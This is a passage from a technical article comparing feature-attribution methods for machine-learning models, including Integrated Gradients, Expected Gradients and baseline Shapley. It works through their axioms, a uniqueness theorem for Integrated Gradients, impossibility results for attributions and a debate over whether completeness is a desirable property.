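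With 5 to 10 baselines per image, the weighted average had a better deletion score than EG on all six image classifiers tested. The score improved from 0.045 to 0.029 for ResNet50 and by 24 to 34 per cent for the other networks. But the weights are larger for baselines whose attributions do well at masking, and the deletion score measures almost the same thing. Overlap with the outline of the object is a more independent test, and on it ResNet50 improved from 0.390 to 0.447. However, a network can also rely on the background, so a faithful attribution needn't match the outline.

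Tran and colleagues also prove that weighting reduces variance, but they assume the weights are inversely proportional to the variance of IG for each baseline. Weights based on masking need not satisfy this assumption.

The weighted average is EG with a different $D$ for every input and every model. Its attributions sum to $f(x) - \sum_k w_k f(b^{(k)})$, where $w_k$ is the weight of baseline $b^{(k)}$, so two inputs may have different reference outputs even with the same set of baselines. Linearity can also fail, because $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$ each have their own weights, so the attributions for $f_1 + f_2$ needn't equal the sum of the attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$.

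In Shapley Integrated Gradients, Liu and colleagues adapt the baselines in another way. They start with one default input $b$, choose a random set of features, and set these to their values in $x$. They compute IG from each mixture to $x$ and average the results. The mixtures are the corners of the box that baseline Shapley uses, so they hope to approximate Shapley values with the smaller amount of computation that IG needs.

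The limit is still not the Shapley value. With two features, the method uses mixtures with zero or one feature from $x$ equally often. For $x_1x_2^2$ with $b = (0,0)$ and $x = (1,1)$, it gives $(5/12, 7/12)$, which is between IG's $(1/3, 2/3)$ and baseline Shapley's $(1/2, 1/2)$. For $x_1 + x_2$, it gives each feature $3/4$ instead of 1. Liu and colleagues aim only for the correct proportions between features, which the method gives for $x_1 + x_2$ but not for $x_1x_2^2$. They acknowledge two sources of error, the limited number of mixtures and the use of IG in place of a true marginal contribution. More sampling reduces only the error from the limited number of mixtures.

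Their pseudocode also differs from the Shapley value in how it weights coalition sizes. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight, but the pseudocode picks a size with probability proportional to the weight of a single coalition of that size. With ten players, about 86 per cent of the mixtures then contain either none or nine of them, compared with 20 per cent under Shapley weighting.

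### Axioms that separate IG from baseline Shapley

Fixing the baseline still leaves a choice between IG and baseline Shapley. Both satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy (a feature that the model ignores gets zero) and symmetry (interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions). Neither depends on the units of the features, so switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change the attributions.

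Infinitely many methods share these properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a theorem that describes most of them. Besides completeness, linearity and dummy, the theorem requires that no attribution is negative if the output never falls as features move from $b$ towards $x$. For real-analytic models, every method that meets these conditions is an average of path integrals over paths on which no feature reverses direction. IG uses one such path and baseline Shapley averages over $d!$ of them, so choosing between the two requires further axioms.

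IG satisfies the proportionality axiom, but baseline Shapley does not. The axiom says that if the model depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, attributions must be proportional to the features' values. IG satisfies it because the partial derivatives of such a model are all equal. For the earlier function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, IG's attributions of 180 and 36 are in the ratio 5 to 1, but baseline Shapley's 170 and 46 are not. The axiom comes from cost sharing, where it is reasonable to divide the return on a joint investment in proportion to the money each person put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural in machine learning, where the features are often different kinds of quantity.

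The demand monotonicity axiom favours baseline Shapley. It says that if the output never falls when feature $i$ rises, then raising $x_i$ alone never lowers the attribution of feature $i$. Baseline Shapley satisfies this because every marginal contribution of feature $i$ has the form $f(x_i, \cdot) - f(b_i, \cdot)$, and raising $x_i$ changes only the first term, which cannot fall.

Two electrical resistors in parallel show how IG fails. Their combined resistance is

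$$f(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1x_2}{x_1+x_2}.$$

With a zero baseline and $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 raises the combined resistance from 0.5 to 0.75. The first resistor's attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.375 under baseline Shapley but falls from 0.25 to 0.1875 under IG. The line from the baseline to $(3,1)$ runs through a region where the second resistor limits the output, so IG attributes more of the output to the second resistor.

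The minimum of two features is an extreme case. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, IG gives the whole output of 1 to feature 2. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both features have moved. Sundararajan and Najmi mistakenly report 2.5 and $-1.5$ for baseline Shapley.

In cost sharing, baseline Shapley corresponds to the Shapley–Shubik rule and IG to the Aumann–Shapley rule. Of the two, only the Shapley–Shubik rule satisfies demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi use results from that field to argue that, given the other axioms, baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity and IG is the only one that satisfies proportionality. Lundstrom and colleagues criticised the transfer of these results to machine learning, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave a new proof for IG.

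*Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, a LessWrong post about tracing influence between the layers of a network, offers another argument for IG. It sketches a proof that only IG is consistent under changes of coordinates. When the features are replaced with linear combinations of them, a straight line stays straight, but the edges of the box do not stay edges. For example, the input to $(x_1+x_2)^3$ can be described by $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$. The model then depends only on $u$, which gets all 216, or 36 per unit. Converting this back to the original features gives the same attributions as IG, not those of baseline Shapley. This consistency matters more for hidden layers, where the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary, than for income and age.

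### A uniqueness theorem for IG

One of the theorems of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn uses symmetric monotonicity. Write $A_i(f)$ for the attribution of feature $i$ and $\Delta_i = x_i - b_i$ for its change. The axiom has two parts:

- If $\partial f/\partial x_i \le \partial g/\partial x_j$ everywhere in the box between $b$ and $x$, then $A_i(f)/\Delta_i \le A_j(g)/\Delta_j$, provided that neither change is zero.
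- A feature with $\Delta_i = 0$ gets zero.

So if the model responds more strongly to one feature than to another at every point, the first should get at least as much attribution per unit of change. IG satisfies this because $\mathrm{IG}_i/\Delta_i$ is the average partial derivative along the line. Baseline Shapley doesn't, since in the cubic example it gives 34 per unit to feature 1 and 46 to feature 2, even though the two partial derivatives are equal everywhere.

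The theorem is that for real-analytic models, IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. A short proof starts with functions of the form

$$g(x) = \Big(\sum_j c_j (x_j - b_j)\Big)^k.$$

The partial derivative of $g$ with respect to feature $i$ is $c_i$ times a factor that is the same for all features. At every point, then, $c_j g$ responds to feature $i$ exactly as $c_i g$ responds to feature $j$. Applying the axiom in both directions, and using linearity, gives

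$$c_j\,\frac{A_i(g)}{\Delta_i} = c_i\,\frac{A_j(g)}{\Delta_j}.$$

The attributions are therefore proportional to $c_i\Delta_i$. Completeness fixes their total at $s^k$, where $s = \sum_j c_j\Delta_j$, so if $s$ isn't zero,

$$A_i(g) = c_i\Delta_i\,s^{k-1}.$$

IG gives the same value. Any polynomial is a constant plus a weighted sum of such powers with $s \neq 0$. The constant contributes nothing by the dummy axiom, so linearity extends the result to all polynomials.

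The last step extends the result from polynomials to other models. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a polynomial $p$ whose partial derivative for feature $i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of that of $f$ throughout the box. Comparing $f$ with $p + \varepsilon x_i$ and $p - \varepsilon x_i$ shows that $A_i(f)/\Delta_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $A_i(p)/\Delta_i$. The same is true of IG. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, $A_i(f) = \mathrm{IG}_i$.

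Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the theorem to ReLU networks, wherever IG exists, with a version of the symmetric monotonicity axiom that doesn't need derivatives. The result gives someone who accepts this axiom a reason to use IG. But no method can satisfy both symmetric monotonicity and demand monotonicity along with the other axioms, so someone who prefers demand monotonicity has a reason to reject symmetric monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where IG is suitable.

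### Which properties survive averaging

The axioms apply to a single baseline, whereas EG averages over many. For a $D$ that doesn't depend on $f$ or $x$, the properties carry over as follows:

| Property | IG | Baseline Shapley | After averaging over $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | yes | yes | Holds, relative to the mean baseline output |
| Linearity and dummy | yes | yes | Hold |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | Holds if $D$ is symmetric in the two features |
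| Demand monotonicity | no | yes | Holds for random-baseline Shapley |
| Proportionality | yes | no | Fails for EG in general |
| Symmetric monotonicity | yes | no | Fails for EG in general |

Symmetry needs its extra condition even for $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. If both features equal 2 in the input but their baselines average 1.2 and 1.7, their EG values are 0.8 and 0.3.

EG loses the two properties specific to IG, for example when $f(x) = (x_1+x_2)^2$, the input is $(2,1)$, and the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are equally likely. IG gives $(6,3)$ from the first baseline and $(0,5)$ from the second, so the EG value is $(3,4)$. This isn't proportional to the input or to the average change from the baselines, $(1,1)$, even though the two partial derivatives are equal everywhere. Feature 2 gets more because only it changes along the path from the second baseline, where the slope is steeper on average.

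The uniqueness theorems for IG therefore support EG only indirectly, for someone who wants to use IG for each baseline and average the results over $D$. Random-baseline Shapley keeps demand monotonicity, because if the attribution for each baseline never falls, the average can't fall either.

### When exact attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, question whether people can learn what they want to know from complete and linear methods. Their definition of IG averages over a baseline distribution, so their results cover EG as well as SHAP. Because the results concern exact attributions, better convergence can't solve the problem.

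The user in their theorem wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its value in $x$. For example, does raising the feature raise the output, or lower it? The user sees only the attributions. The theorem has two conditions:

- The baseline distribution gives some probability to values of feature $j$ outside this range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include those that behave in either of the two ways within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size typically qualify.

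Under these conditions, any rule for deciding between the two behaviours satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the model that makes it lowest. Guessing by coin toss, without using the attributions, achieves equality.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls with slope $-1$, so its output at 1 is also 1. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, even though raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The gradient at the input distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for A and $-1$ for B. For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues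 use models that depend only on feature $j$, for which linearity and completeness together determine that feature's attribution.

The theorem covers the worst-case model, so by itself it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for the functions $ax^n - x$, with input 1 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the mean of $b^n$ over the baselines is between $1/2$ and 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at the input for at least a quarter of the models. For instance, with $n = 2$ and baselines of $\pm\sqrt{0.6}$, the signs differ for about 30 per cent of the models.

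They also ran experiments in which they trained ten networks for each data set, computed attributions for 20 test examples, and varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range to see how the models responded. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at finding features to which the model is insensitive. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

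These results show that a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, although attributions are commonly read this way. Attributions are still meaningful. In the example, an attribution of 1 correctly measures the whole change in output from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, but the user asked about small changes near $x$. Axioms specify what a method measures, but whether that measurement is useful depends on the task.

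Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise users to define the task first and then, if it concerns the effect of changing a feature, to change the feature and run the model. Their check used 20 runs per feature and example. The theorem doesn't apply, and attributions may do better, if all the baselines are within $\delta$ of the input on the feature in question or if the user knows that the model is linear.

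### Is completeness worth having?

Commenters on LessWrong have disputed whether completeness is a desirable property in the first place. A sceptic can point to two functions of binary features, AND and OR:

$$f_{\text{AND}}(x) = x_1x_2, \qquad f_{\text{OR}}(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the outputs of AND and OR both rise from 0 to 1. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give each feature $1/2$ in both cases, so its attributions can't distinguish a model that needs both features from one that needs either. Ablation, which switches one feature at a time back to its baseline value, gives each feature 1 for AND and 0 for OR. These values sum to 2 and 0 rather than 1, but each correctly measures how much the output drops when that feature alone is switched.

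The argument for completeness is that attributions need a common scale. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, as a contribution to a known change in output. By contrast, ablation assigns no importance to either feature in the OR model, although the two together account for the whole change. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, still name completeness as the reason path methods are especially appealing. They criticise existing methods for using a path that runs through individual inputs and gives the user no control over the resolution of the explanation.

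Someone who is unsure can compute both. Ablating every feature takes $d + 1$ model evaluations, and comparing the sum of the effects with the change in output gives information that complete attributions leave out. In these two examples, a sum above the change means the features work only together, and a sum below it means they can replace each other.
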